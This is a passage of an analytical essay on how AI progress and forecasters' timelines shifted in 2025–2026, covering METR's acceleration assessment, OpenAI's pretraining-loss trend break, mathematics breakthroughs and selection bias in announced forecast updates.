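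How much progress sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress since around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures but not on a fourth, which was built from programming tasks that give a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Someone who had predicted slow progress in judgement would have had little reason to revise that forecast.

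Progress may have sped up again in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

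Tom Davidson's model had underestimated the growth of effective compute, and he was surprised in the same direction again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent such an explosion.

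### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders a rare look at how OpenAI's pretraining loss, the kind of measure the 2020 scaling papers studied, had changed over time. It reported how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted the same held-out material from OpenAI's own code before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, the drop over the nine months to November would have taken more than five years.

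Nobody could have predicted this break by extending the earlier line. But in *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that it matches public information about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. Its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the slow period was unusual, and OpenAI was catching up after a delay. Greenblatt had written in the spring that he expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, mostly at this stage, with large returns. So an attentive outsider could have expected faster progress, though probably not seven times faster.

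The loss record is also of little use for judging the surprises of 2024 and 2025. Kaplan, who led the January 2020 scaling paper and is now at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss was falling slowly in the same years that time horizons began to grow faster. In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the loss broke its trend but two broad indices of capability did not, and METR researchers hypothesized in early December that this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output.

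### Patel, Erdil and the results in mathematics

In July 2026 Wiblin said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not happened yet, and he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more. Within three weeks several systems had perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Wiblin had at first expected too much too soon, then lowered his expectations just before these results.

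The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in November 2026, largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. He had been a prominent advocate of longer timelines, and had written that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

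How much the mathematics should have changed his view depends on what he had expected and on how similar AI research is to mathematics. Proofs are easy to check, and forecasters had long expected AI to do best where a computer can check the answer. Wiblin already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so a single research result in May did not change his dates. Patel's update makes more sense if solving famous open problems takes original ideas and judgement that also matter in AI research. METR's tests of judgement are some evidence against this, since models did much worse on them.

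The researcher Ege Erdil saw the same results and still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. According to Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey, he and Lifland disagreed less about how fast scores would rise than about what high scores mean, which helps explain why test results have not changed his forecast more. But 2040 is only 14 years away, and Epoch AI had described him as arguing for a wait of several decades. If those estimates refer to roughly the same thing, his forecast has moved earlier too.

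### Forecasts that ran too fast, and who announces an update

Some forecasts were too early. The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario in early 2026 and found that events had moved at about 65% of the pace it described. In August the team put the figure at 70% to 90%. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects this to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. He has since moved his own forecast earlier, but his later estimate of under 30% by the end of 2028 still makes Anthropic's prediction unlikely.

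People can also extrapolate a jump too far. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in the spring of 2026, seemed to bring six months of progress in three. Wiblin found that progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months. He suspected that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model sooner than the trend implied, and that similar jumps would follow whenever a company did so. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests a more lasting acceleration, though with wide uncertainty.

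The updates people hear about are a biased sample. Patel, Davidson and Greenblatt had news to announce because AI had surprised them. A forecaster whose median stays at 2027 for two years, as Kokotajlo's did, has no such news, and someone who expected less from AI and saw less may never write about it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and praised them two months later. His reversal became well known, but it doesn't show how many programmers had expected the agents to work. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines, but he doesn't say how many people's timelines stayed the same.

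Regular publication helps with this, because forecasters then report changes in both directions. The AI Futures Project began planning quarterly updates in 2026, after it had published the later dates of 2025. The 2025 survey is a stronger check, because it kept the forecasts of people who turned out to be right as well as those of people who were surprised. But most participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so their good record on test scores is weak evidence of how well economists, superforecasters or ordinary machine-learning researchers would have done.
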